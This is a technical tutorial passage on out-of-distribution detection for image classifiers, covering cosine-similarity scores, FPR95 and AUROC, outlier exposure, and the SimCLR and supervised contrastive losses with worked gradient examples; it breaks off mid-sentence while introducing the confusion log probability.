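# Contrastive Training and Cosine Similarity for Out-of-Distribution Detection

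## What out-of-distribution detection is and how embeddings are used for it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input differs in kind from the data a model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. For example, an ordinary classifier that sorts photographs into ten everyday objects, such as cups, chairs and clocks, has no output for "none of these". If it is given a photograph of a street sign, it still returns one of its ten classes, perhaps "clock" if the sign is round. An OOD detector is an additional test that should flag the street sign and accept photographs of the ten objects.

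Photographs of the ten known objects are in-distribution (ID). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, separates ID from OOD images by label. A blurred photograph of a cup is still ID because "cup" is still its correct label, while a sharp photograph of a street sign is OOD. The paper's formal definition requires practically all the probability mass of the OOD data to lie where the ID data have none. Benchmarks approximate this by using, as OOD data, a dataset that shares no classes with the ID dataset.

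### Why a classifier can be confident about a street sign

A classifier computes one number $a_c$ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{a_j}}$$

Training with cross-entropy minimises $-\log p_y(x)$ on each training image $x$, where $y$ is the correct class. The probabilities over the ten known classes must sum to one, so the classifier has to assign all of the street sign's probability to those classes. The loss only constrains the outputs on training images, none of which show street signs.

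The exponential in the softmax function adds to the problem. If nine logits are 0 and the tenth is 3, the tenth class gets 69% of the probability. If the tenth logit is 5, it gets 94%. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) attribute much of the misplaced confidence to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its top probability averaged 91%.

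*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, can be almost certain of a class for inputs far from the training data. Such a network splits the input space into finitely many regions and acts as a linear function plus a constant within each. As an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays in a single region. There, under a mild condition on the weights, the gap between the largest logit and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier, so the top probability tends to 1. The paper acknowledges that the proof does not carry over directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. But a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave its top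 class an average probability of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and still gave 80% on photographs of house numbers.

So the probability is a poor guide as an absolute number, but it can still rank inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-10 classifier averaged a probability of 72% on photographs of scenes, yet a random CIFAR-10 test image scored higher than a random scene about 95% of the time.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

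The alternative is to look at where an input lands inside the network. An encoder $f$ turns an image into a vector of features, 512 numbers long in the CIFAR-10 network of Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. Contrastive methods, which train by pulling related images together and pushing others apart, usually add a projection head $h$, a small network that compresses the features further, commonly to 128 numbers. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, write the resulting embedding as

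$$z = \frac{h(f(x))}{\lVert h(f(x)) \rVert}$$

Dividing each embedding by its length puts it on a sphere of radius 1, so embeddings differ only in direction. At test time, many detectors drop the head and scale the encoder's features to length 1 instead. Sun and colleagues compared the two options on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the encoder's features worked better on every outlier set they tried. They suspect that the much smaller head loses information. The formulas below work for either vector.

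The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

For vectors of length one the denominator is 1, and the squared Euclidean distance becomes

$$\lVert u-v \rVert^2 = \lVert u \rVert^2 + \lVert v \rVert^2 - 2u^\top v = 2 - 2\cos(u,v)$$

On the unit sphere, a cosine of 1 means distance 0, a cosine of 0 means distance $\sqrt{2}$, and a cosine of −1 means distance 2, the sphere's diameter. Distance falls as cosine rises, so ranking an image's neighbours by highest cosine gives the same order as ranking them by smallest distance, whichever measure a paper reports.

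The equivalence fails without the scaling. ID inputs tend to produce longer feature vectors than outliers, and two long vectors can lie far apart even when they point in nearly the same direction. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, scaling the features to length one cut the share of outliers the detector wrongly accepted by about 61 percentage points.

### Four detection scores

A detection score condenses all this into one number per input. Some papers define it so that high means strange. Here high means familiar.

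The maximum softmax probability (MSP), Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, needs no embedding at all:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x)$$

The nearest-neighbour score compares the input with the stored embeddings of the training set. If $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th most similar of them, then

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \cos(z, z_{(k)})$$

Sun and colleagues use the negated distance, which ranks inputs identically. Using the $k$-th neighbour rather than the first guards against a single odd training image near the outlier. They chose $k=50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k=1000$ for ImageNet. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the classes, but it must store the training embeddings. On ImageNet, a random 1% of them worked nearly as well as the full set.

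The Mahalanobis score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, summarises each class by its mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and all classes together by one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features spread around their class means:

$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c\, -(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

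The inverse matrix gives less weight to departures in directions where the classes vary widely and more weight to those in directions where they hardly vary. This treats each class as a Gaussian cloud. Sun and colleagues tested this assumption statistically on their own embeddings and found that it did not hold. "Mahalanobis" can mean this formula alone or the full method of Lee and colleagues, who also nudged each test image slightly to raise its score and combined scores from several layers. With a CIFAR-10 network and a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the formula alone detected 55% of the house-number photographs and the full method detected 96%.

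Last, the prototype score measures similarity to the nearest of $C$ unit vectors $\mu_c$, each standing for one class:

$$S_{\text{proto}}(x) = \max_c\, \cos(z, \mu_c)$$

When all vectors have length one and $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the Mahalanobis score reduces to cosine similarity, up to a constant and a factor of two.

Cosine similarity can help detect an out-of-distribution input even when softmax assigns it a high probability. Suppose the street sign's embedding has cosine 0.55 with the "clock" prototype and 0.1 with the other nine, and that the logits are ten times the cosines. Softmax then gives "clock" a probability of 91%. A real clock with cosine 0.95 for "clock" and 0.1 for the others would get 99.8%. Both probabilities are high because softmax only compares the classes with one another, but the cosines of 0.55 and 0.95 are much easier to tell apart.

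### Thresholds, FPR95 and AUROC

The detector accepts an input as ID when its score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Developers usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which they can do without any outliers.

Suppose that, of twenty photographs of known objects, eighteen have prototype scores of 0.80 or above, one scores 0.72 and one scores 0.51. Five street signs score 0.78, 0.66, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.30. Accepting 95% of the known objects means accepting nineteen, so the threshold is 0.72. One of the five signs, which scores 0.78, is wrongly accepted, so the FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is 20%.

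AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. The 20 ID objects and 5 OOD signs form 100 pairs. The sign at 0.78 scores below eighteen objects, the signs at 0.66 and 0.55 score below nineteen each, and the last two score below all twenty. The order is therefore correct in 96 pairs, so the AUROC is 96%. Random guessing would give 50%.

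The same change can affect the two measures very differently. If the sign at 0.78 had scored 0.71, the AUROC would have risen only to 97%, while the FPR95 would have dropped from 20% to zero.

Papers also disagree about which class is "positive", which changes what FPR95 measures. Lee, Sun and Ming and their colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers the detector mistakes for ID. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the detector ODIN, does the same. But Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat outliers as positive, as do Zhang and colleagues. Their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the outliers. In the example, the detector has to catch all five signs to reach 95%, and it then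 wrongly flags two of the twenty objects, so the same scores give an FPR95 of 10% instead of 20%. AUROC doesn't change, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves every pair in the same order.

### Training sets and test outliers

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 training images of 32 × 32 pixels, in ten and a hundred classes. The larger experiments use ImageNet-1K, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes, or subsets such as ImageNet-200. Zhang and colleagues pair them with these test outliers:

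| Training set | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. SSB-hard takes 980 further categories from a larger version of ImageNet, and NINCO is a hand-checked set of 5,879 images. Many papers on contrastive detection, including those by Sun et al. and Ming et al., also test on the scene collections LSUN and iSUN.

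Near-OOD inputs resemble the training classes, while far-OOD inputs clearly do not. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD data differ from the training data only in what they depict, and far-OOD data also differ in style. For the classifier of everyday objects, a street sign would be near-OOD because it is another manufactured object in an ordinary photograph, and a close-up of tree bark would be far-OOD.

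The division between near-OOD and far-OOD sets is less principled on ImageNet. Its thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues found it hard to divide the outlier sets by meaning, so they grouped them by how difficult they were for existing detectors. Low near-OOD results on ImageNet therefore follow partly from the definition. On CIFAR-100, near-OOD sets can even be easier to detect than far-OOD ones. MSP reached an AUROC of 80.3% on the near sets and 77.8% on the far ones.

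Detection scores computed from embeddings do not always beat those computed from predicted probabilities. On ordinary cross-entropy networks, Zhang and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour score beat MSP on CIFAR-10 near-OOD, at 90.6% against 88.0%, but trailed it on ImageNet-1K near-OOD, at 71.1% against 76.0%. Training on distances between embeddings also does not guarantee better detection. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) compared cross-entropy with three alternatives, two of which train on such distances, and found cross-entropy the most consistent. The study did not test the contrastive losses with large batches and special augmentations, and each alternative had its own detection score, so the result applies to combinations of loss and score.

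### Outlier exposure

All the scores above can work with a network that has never met an outlier. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed showing it some. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a second term to the cross-entropy loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c(x')\Big]$$

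Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $D_{\text{in}}$ for the training data and $D_{\text{aux}}$ for a collection of auxiliary outliers, which are real images from outside the known classes. The weight $\lambda$, which is not the threshold above, was 0.5 in the image experiments. The second term is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability. For an image of a street sign, the term is about 4.15 if the network assigns 91% to "clock" and 1% to each of the other nine classes, and 2.30 if it assigns 10% to every class.

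Hendrycks and colleagues took the outliers for their CIFAR networks from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures, after removing the images that also appear in CIFAR. Ten more passes of training lowered the FPR95 of MSP, measured here as false alarms on familiar images, from 34.9% to 9.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.7% to 38.5% on CIFAR-100. Using real, varied pictures seems to be important, because when the team used images distorted with noise instead, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new outliers.

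The auxiliary outliers must not share classes with the test outliers, or the task turns into ordinary classification. Zhang and colleagues admit that the first OpenOOD had this flaw. After they removed the overlap, training with auxiliary outliers still raised near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 88.0% with plain MSP to 94.8%. On ImageNet-200, it raised near-OOD AUROC by only 1.5 points and made far-OOD detection about a point worse.

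Outlier exposure acts on the output probabilities, so it affects the embeddings only indirectly. In *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) plotted the features of a CIFAR-10 network before and after such training. Unseen outliers had moved away from the classes the network was trained on, but they still lay almost entirely in the same subspace, leaving the other available dimensions largely unused.

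## The SimCLR and supervised contrastive losses, step by step

Contrastive losses act directly on the embeddings. They compare each image's embedding with the others in its batch and change the angles between them. Most contrastive detection methods start from either the SimCLR loss or the supervised contrastive loss, SupCon. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which needs no labels. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues, 2020) introduced SupCon.

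### One training batch

This example uses a batch of three photographs: a blue cup, a white cup and a clock. Real batches are far larger (Chen and colleagues used up to 8,192 images), but the steps are the same.

1. Alter each photograph twice at random, for example by cropping it and distorting its colours. This gives six altered copies, or "views", two per photograph.
2. Pass every view through the encoder. With the ResNet-50 network that both papers use, each view becomes 2,048 features.
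3. Pass the features through the projection head.
4. Scale each output to length one. The result is the embedding $z$.
5. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair of views. Six views give 15 cosines, and $N$ photographs give $N(2N-1)$.
6. Let each view in turn serve as the "anchor", compute its loss from its cosines with the other five, average the six losses, and adjust the encoder and head to lower the average.

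After training, both papers discard the head and keep the encoder. Chen and colleagues found that a simple classifier was over ten percentage points more accurate on the encoder's features than on the head's output. To see what information the head loses, they added random rotations to the training alterations, then tried to predict each image's rotation from either vector. Accuracy was 67.6% with the encoder's features and 25.6% with the head's output, compared with 25% for guessing. Both vectors had 2,048 numbers in this test, so the head's small size, which Sun and colleagues suspected, cannot be the only reason it loses information. Training also pushes the head to give both views of a photograph the same output, which removes information about how the views differ.

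Without the scaling in step 4, the network can make the softmax arbitrarily sharp just by lengthening its vectors, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*. When Chen and colleagues left out the scaling, the network matched up views more accurately (92% against 88%), but the ImageNet accuracy of a classifier trained on its features fell from 64% to 57%.

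### The SimCLR loss

For an anchor $i$, let $j$ be the other view of the same photograph and $A(i)$ the set of all views except the anchor. The loss is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_j/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

Each dot product is a cosine similarity, which the loss divides by the temperature $\tau$ before taking the exponential. View $j$ is the positive, and the other $2N-2$ views are the negatives.

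This loss is the cross-entropy for picking the anchor's partner out of all the other views, with the cosines divided by $\tau$ as the logits. It is also known as NT-Xent or, in its general form, InfoNCE.

Suppose $\tau = 0.5$ and the anchor has a positive at cosine 0.9 and two negatives at 0.5 and 0.1:

| View | Cosine | $e^{\text{cosine}/0.5}$ | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.9 | 6.05 | 0.606 |
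| Nearer negative | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.272 |
| Farther negative | 0.1 | 1.22 | 0.122 |

The loss is $-\log 0.606$, or about 0.50. It would be 1.10 if all three views were equally similar to the anchor. It can't reach zero because cosines only range from −1 to 1, and even if the positive had a cosine of 1 with the anchor and both negatives had −1, the loss would be 0.04.

### What labels change

In SimCLR, the white cup is a negative for the blue cup, just as the clock is. SupCon uses the labels to make it a positive. If $P(i)$ is the set of all other views with the anchor's label, and $|P(i)|$ is their number, then

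$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} \log \frac{e^{z_i\cdot z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}$$

When the anchor is a view of the blue cup, SimCLR has one positive and four negatives. SupCon has three positives (the other view of the blue cup and both views of the white cup) and two negatives. In a batch of 256 images from equally common classes, SupCon gives an anchor about 52 positives on CIFAR-10 and about 6 on CIFAR-100. If no other image in the batch shares the anchor's label, SupCon reduces to SimCLR.

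Labels could help by removing same-class images from the negatives or by drawing those images together. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) studies the first effect alone. It proves a bound on the gap between SimCLR's kind of loss and a version that removes same-class images from the negatives but still has a single positive. The gap should be small when there are many classes, because few negatives share the anchor's class. On ImageNet, only about one in a thousand does, compared with one in ten on CIFAR-10. So I expect most of SupCon's distinctive effect to come from the extra positives, at least on datasets with many classes.

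Khosla and colleagues tested the trained encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its features. On CIFAR-10, SupCon reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for cross-entropy and 93.6% for SimCLR. On ImageNet, SupCon reached 78.7%, cross-entropy 78.2% and SimCLR 70.2%. These accuracies are for classifying images into known classes and don't measure how well a model detects unknown ones.

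### The pull and the push

The logarithm of a fraction is a difference, so SupCon splits into two parts:

$$\ell_i^{\text{sup}} = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{\tau}\, z_i\cdot \bar z_i}_{\text{pull}} \;+\; \underbrace{\log \sum_{a\in A(i)} e^{z_i\cdot z_a/\tau}}_{\text{push}}$$

Here $\bar z_i$ is the average of the positives' embeddings. The first part is small when the anchor points towards that average, and the second is small when the anchor is far from everything else in the batch. *OOD Aware Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Seifi, Chumerin and colleagues, 2023) calls the two parts "tightness" and "contrast", and adds separate terms to push outliers away.

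The second part of SimCLR's loss is the same as SupCon's. Jeong and Hero (2025) observe in *Generalizing Supervised Contrastive learning* that the only difference is that SupCon pulls the anchor towards an average of its class instead of a single partner. They worry that a mislabelled photograph influences this average as much as a correctly labelled one. But when they shuffled 30% of CIFAR-10's labels, SupCon still reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for cross-entropy.

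The push applies to every view in $A(i)$, and that includes the positives. This has an odd consequence, which shows up in the gradient.

### The gradient

Write $s_a$ for the anchor's cosine with view $a$, and $q_a$ for that view's softmax weight:

$$q_a = \frac{e^{s_a/\tau}}{\sum_{b\in A(i)} e^{s_b/\tau}}$$

The SimCLR loss is then $-s_j/\tau + \log\sum_a e^{s_a/\tau}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to any $s_a$ is $q_a/\tau$. The first term adds $-1/\tau$ for the positive alone. For a negative $n$ and the positive $j$, this gives

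$$\frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_n} = \frac{q_n}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_i}{\partial s_j} = -\frac{1-q_j}{\tau}$$

Training moves against the derivative, so it lowers each negative's cosine in proportion to its softmax weight and raises the positive's cosine. The weights sum to one, so the negatives' weights total $1-q_j$. The pull on the positive therefore equals the sum of the pushes on the negatives, as *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss* (2020) notes.

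In the worked example, the push on the nearer negative is 0.272/0.5, or 0.54, and the push on the farther one is 0.122/0.5, or 0.24. The pull on the positive is 0.79. Recomputing the loss gives consistent results. Lowering the nearer negative's similarity from 0.5 to 0.4 cuts the loss by 0.051, while lowering the farther one's from 0.1 to 0 cuts it by 0.022. A lower temperature would increase the nearer negative's share of the push.

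This weighting seems to be a large part of why the loss works. Chen and colleagues compared SimCLR's loss with a margin loss and a logistic loss, neither of which weights negatives against one another. On ImageNet, SimCLR's loss reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 50.9% for the margin loss and 51.6% for the logistic loss. Explicitly selecting harder negatives raised the other two to about 58%.

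The derivatives above are with respect to the cosines, but the network outputs a vector that is then scaled to length one. Khosla and colleagues show that this scaling multiplies each view's contribution to the gradient by $\sqrt{1-s_a^2}$ and divides it by the unscaled vector's length. If that length is 1, the pull of 0.79 in the example shrinks to 0.34, because the positive is already close, while the pushes become 0.47 and 0.24. For a positive at cosine 0.99, the factor is just 0.14. Positives that already match well therefore contribute little to the gradient compared with those that are still far away.

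### When SupCon pushes a positive away

For SupCon, the push on a negative is the same as before, but the derivative for a positive $p$ becomes

$$\frac{\partial \ell_i^{\text{sup}}}{\partial s_p} = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(q_p - \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\right)$$

This can be greater than zero. If the view at cosine 0.5 is another cup, the anchor has positives at 0.9 and 0.5 and one negative at 0.1. The softmax weights are unchanged, and $1/|P(i)|$ is 0.5. The loss pulls the positive at 0.5 toward the anchor with a strength of 0.46, but it pushes the positive at 0.9 away with a strength of 0.21 because that positive's weight, 0.606, is above 0.5.

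In *SINCERE*, Feeney and Hughes (2023) identified this problem, which they call intra-class repulsion. Their loss leaves the other positives out of the denominator, so each positive competes only with negatives. They report wider separation between classes, and better accuracy than SupCon on four of six datasets when they reused the features for new classification tasks.

I don't think the repulsion is as damaging as it sounds. *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Graf, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) proves that SupCon reaches its minimum only when every class collapses to a single point and those points are equally far apart. The proof assumes equally common classes, enough dimensions, and an encoder that can place the training images anywhere. The gradient is consistent with this result. Once all the positives are equally close to the anchor, each has a weight below $1/|P(i)|$, because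 the negatives have some of the total weight, so the loss pulls all the positives toward the anchor. The repulsion evens out the positives' distances without changing where training should end up. Real training stops before that point, however, so the repulsion could still contribute to the difference that Feeney and Hughes measured.

### Inside or outside the logarithm

The formula for SupCon above sums over positives outside the logarithm. Khosla and colleagues also tried moving the sum inside:

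$$\ell_i^{\text{in}} = -\log\left(\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)} q_p\right)$$

Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, a paper on OOD detection, print a third version. Their equation 1 has the sum inside the logarithm and the factor $1/|P(i)|$ outside:

$$\ell_i^{\text{CSI}} = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\log\sum_{p\in P(i)} q_p$$

All of these are identical when there is one positive, so SimCLR is unaffected. With positives at 0.9 and 0.5 and a negative at 0.1, they behave quite differently:

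| Loss | Value | Positive at 0.9 | Positive at 0.5 | Negative at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SupCon (sum outside) | 0.90 | push 0.21 | pull 0.46 | push 0.24 |
| Khosla and colleagues' alternative (sum inside) | 0.82 | pull 0.17 | pull 0.08 | push 0.24 |
| CSI, equation 1 | 0.07 | pull 0.08 | pull 0.04 | push 0.12 |
| SINCERE | 0.28 | pull 0.17 | pull 0.31 | push 0.48 |

With the sum inside the logarithm, one close positive is enough to make the loss small, and distant positives get a weaker pull, so a class could form several loose clusters. With the sum outside, each positive has its own logarithm, and the most distant one gets the strongest pull. On ImageNet, Khosla and colleagues got 78.7% accuracy with the sum outside and 67.4% with it inside. Detection scores that measure the distance to a class prototype should also benefit from compact classes, though I am inferring this from a classification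 result.

The factor in the CSI version shrinks the gradient, so an anchor with 50 positives gets one-fiftieth of the gradient it would get from Khosla and colleagues' inside version. If all classes are equally common in the batch, this is much like lowering the learning rate. Otherwise, the factor gives less weight to anchors from more common classes.

The name of a loss doesn't always identify which version a paper used. Tack and colleagues call their supervised loss SupCLR, but Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, use that name for the version with the sum outside the log. Even "the loss of Khosla et al." is ambiguous, since *Supervision Accelerates Pre-training in Contrastive Semi-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2020) notes that the second version of the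 Khosla paper added a loss missing from the first. If each team's code follows its printed formula, a gap between CSI and SupCon results partly reflects the difference in loss, along with whatever else the papers changed.

### Alignment and uniformity

Wang and Isola describe what SimCLR's kind of loss achieves through two properties. Alignment means that the two views of an image have nearby embeddings. Uniformity means that the embeddings of all images spread evenly over the sphere. They measure each with a quantity that is lower when the property holds better:

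$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}} \lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log \mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}$$

Here $f$ is the whole network up to the scaled embedding, $p_{\text{pos}}$ is the distribution of positive pairs, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of training data, and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants.

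A plain average of cosines would not measure uniformity. Four points on a circle have an average cosine of zero, counting each point with itself, whether they are evenly spaced or placed two at each end of a diameter. With $t=2$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}}$ is −1.35 for the even spacing and −0.69 for the two pairs.

Their main theorem concerns the limit of infinitely many negatives. As the number $M$ of negatives grows, the loss minus $\log M$ approaches

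$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p_{\text{pos}}}\big[f(x)^\top f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-\sim p_{\text{data}}}\, e^{f(x^-)^\top f(x)/\tau}\Big]$$

Perfect alignment minimises the first term, and perfect uniformity minimises the second, if any encoder can achieve it. With a finite training set, no encoder can achieve both, because perfect alignment puts all views of an image at one point, and finitely many points cannot cover a sphere. When Wang and Isola trained directly on the two measures, the features were about as good as those from the contrastive loss, or better, which suggests that alignment and uniformity account for most of the contrastive loss's benefit.

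*The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) argues that embeddings spread out only within the region that alignment favours, and that uniformity is not a global force opposing alignment. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) shows that if the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the uniformity term favours equal variance in every direction.

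Uniformity may make detection harder. If familiar images covered the sphere perfectly evenly, every direction would be equally familiar, and a score based on density could not pick out a street sign. Keshtmand and colleagues found a similar problem with MoCo, a relative of SimCLR that keeps its negatives in a queue. With a MoCo network trained on CIFAR-10, a density score separated house numbers from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only 57%, compared with 96% after supervised contrastive training. A Mahalanobis score that used the class labels reached 91% on the same MoCo features, so they contained useful information that the density score did not capture. SupCon avoids an even spread by gathering each class around its own point, which leaves most of the sphere empty.

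### Inputs outside the training set

The losses don't determine whether a street sign lands in that empty space. Wang and Isola's theorem averages only over training data, and the SimCLR and SupCon losses use only cosines between views of training images. Two encoders could give identical embeddings for every view of the cups, chairs and clocks, while one puts street signs far from all the classes and the other puts them among the clocks. Their losses would be equal, so reducing the loss further can't favour the first encoder over the second.

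A negative for a cup is another familiar image, such as a clock or a chair (or, in SimCLR, another cup). Pushing it away from the cup does not teach the network what an unfamiliar image looks like.

Existing theory offers limited help with OOD detection. Graf and colleagues' proof treats the embeddings as points that can move freely, so it does not apply to images whose embeddings are not among those points. *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization* (2025) argues that a main limitation of existing theory is its assumption that later data come from the same underlying classes as the training data. OOD detection violates this assumption by definition. Even for familiar classes, a low contrastive loss alone may not guarantee good performance on later tasks, according to *Internal Discrepancy for Contrastive Learning* (2026).

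The street sign's position depends on how the encoder generalises, which in turn depends on the features it has learned. Tack and colleagues remark that the features that separate known classes from one another may differ from those that separate known from unknown. Colour is a plausible example. If it doesn't help to tell cups, chairs and clocks apart, SupCon's pull towards the class average favours ignoring it, even though colour might be the easiest way to distinguish a round red sign from a clock.

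## Detecting outliers after contrastive training on familiar data alone

If training on cups, chairs and clocks removes colour from the features, a detector can't use a street sign's colour to reject it. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that contrastive training makes a network less likely to discard such features. Cross-entropy only trains a network to learn enough to separate the classes. SimCLR trains it to distinguish each photograph from all the others, including those of the same class, which requires additional features.

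A toy example uses points with two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two classes that differ only in $x_1$. A network trained with cross-entropy can learn features that don't depend on $x_2$. If it does, a test point with an ordinary $x_1$ and an extreme $x_2$ gets the same features as a training point, so no score computed from those features can flag it. Contrastive training keeps the network sensitive to both coordinates.

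Rich features help only if outliers lie far from the familiar images in feature space. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) argue in *SSD* that they should if the features capture the meaningful content of familiar images, because outliers lack that content.

Neither step is guaranteed. SimCLR keeps the properties that help match two altered copies of a photograph, but the alterations usually include colour distortion, so colour may be lost. Even when a property survives, an outlier can have familiar values of it. For example, a sign can be as round as a clock and as red as some of the cups, so that only the combination of features is unfamiliar. Winkens and colleagues acknowledge that their training can't guarantee that a network learns the features needed to detect near-OOD classes. Their network, which had trained on automobiles and trucks, failed to distinguish pickup trucks and buses from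 those classes.

The argument for SupCon is somewhat different and rests mainly on its compact classes, which leave empty space between them where outliers might land. SupCon's loss is lowest when all images of a class share one embedding. This removes whatever distinguishes one cup from another, although the encoder's features can keep more of this detail than the projection head's output.

### Whether the features become richer

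Winkens and colleagues used a ResNet-50 three times the usual width, with 6,144 features. They trained it with SimCLR alone for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images), then with SimCLR and cross-entropy together for another 100 on CIFAR-10 or 200 on CIFAR-100. Their detection score is a variant of the Mahalanobis score in which each class has its own covariance matrix.

They also added label smoothing, which sets the target probability for the correct class slightly below 1. This stops training from pushing logits towards infinity and keeps each class's features in a tighter cluster. The table gives AUROC in percent, and each arrow points from the training set to the outliers.

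| Training | CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 → SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.9 | 81.1 | 96.7 |
| With label smoothing or SimCLR, but not both | 72.1 to 74.1 | 90.8 to 90.9 | 98.8 to 99.2 |
| With both | 78.3 | 92.9 | 99.5 |

The full method gains 14 points on the hardest pair, but contrastive training accounts for only 4 to 6 of them once label smoothing is in place. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, contrastive training adds about 2 points. The 63.9% baseline on the hardest pair is also unusually low. MSP reaches 77.1% on the same pair in the paper's comparison with earlier detectors, so much of the improvement comes from fixing a score that worked poorly with the ordinary network.

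Winkens and colleagues also offer evidence for richer features from repeated training runs. They trained each network five times and recorded where every outlier ranked among the familiar test images. For CIFAR-10 networks trained with cross-entropy, the rank of a CIFAR-100 image had an average standard deviation of 20.7 percentage points across runs. With the full method, this fell to 10.6. They suggest that cross-entropy training produces features useful for detecting near outliers only by chance, so each run produces different ones. But contrastive training or label smoothing alone lowered the figure to about 13, and there is no obvious reason label smoothing would make features richer, so tighter clusters may explain most of the effect.

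Keshtmand and colleagues measured richness more directly, by checking how evenly the variance of the training features spreads across directions. MoCo, which is related to SimCLR, gave the most even spread on all five training sets. SupCon's features were also more evenly spread than cross-entropy's, except on CIFAR-100. These results support the first step of the argument for SimCLR-style training and, more weakly, for SupCon.

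### Measuring how near an outlier is

Winkens and colleagues wanted to know which outliers benefit most, so they introduced the confusion log probability (CLP). They trained five classifiers on a pool of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise, 486 classes in all. If $c_k(x)$ is the average probability the five give to class $k$, $\mathcal{C}_{\text{in}}$ the set of familiar classes and $D$ a set of outliers, then

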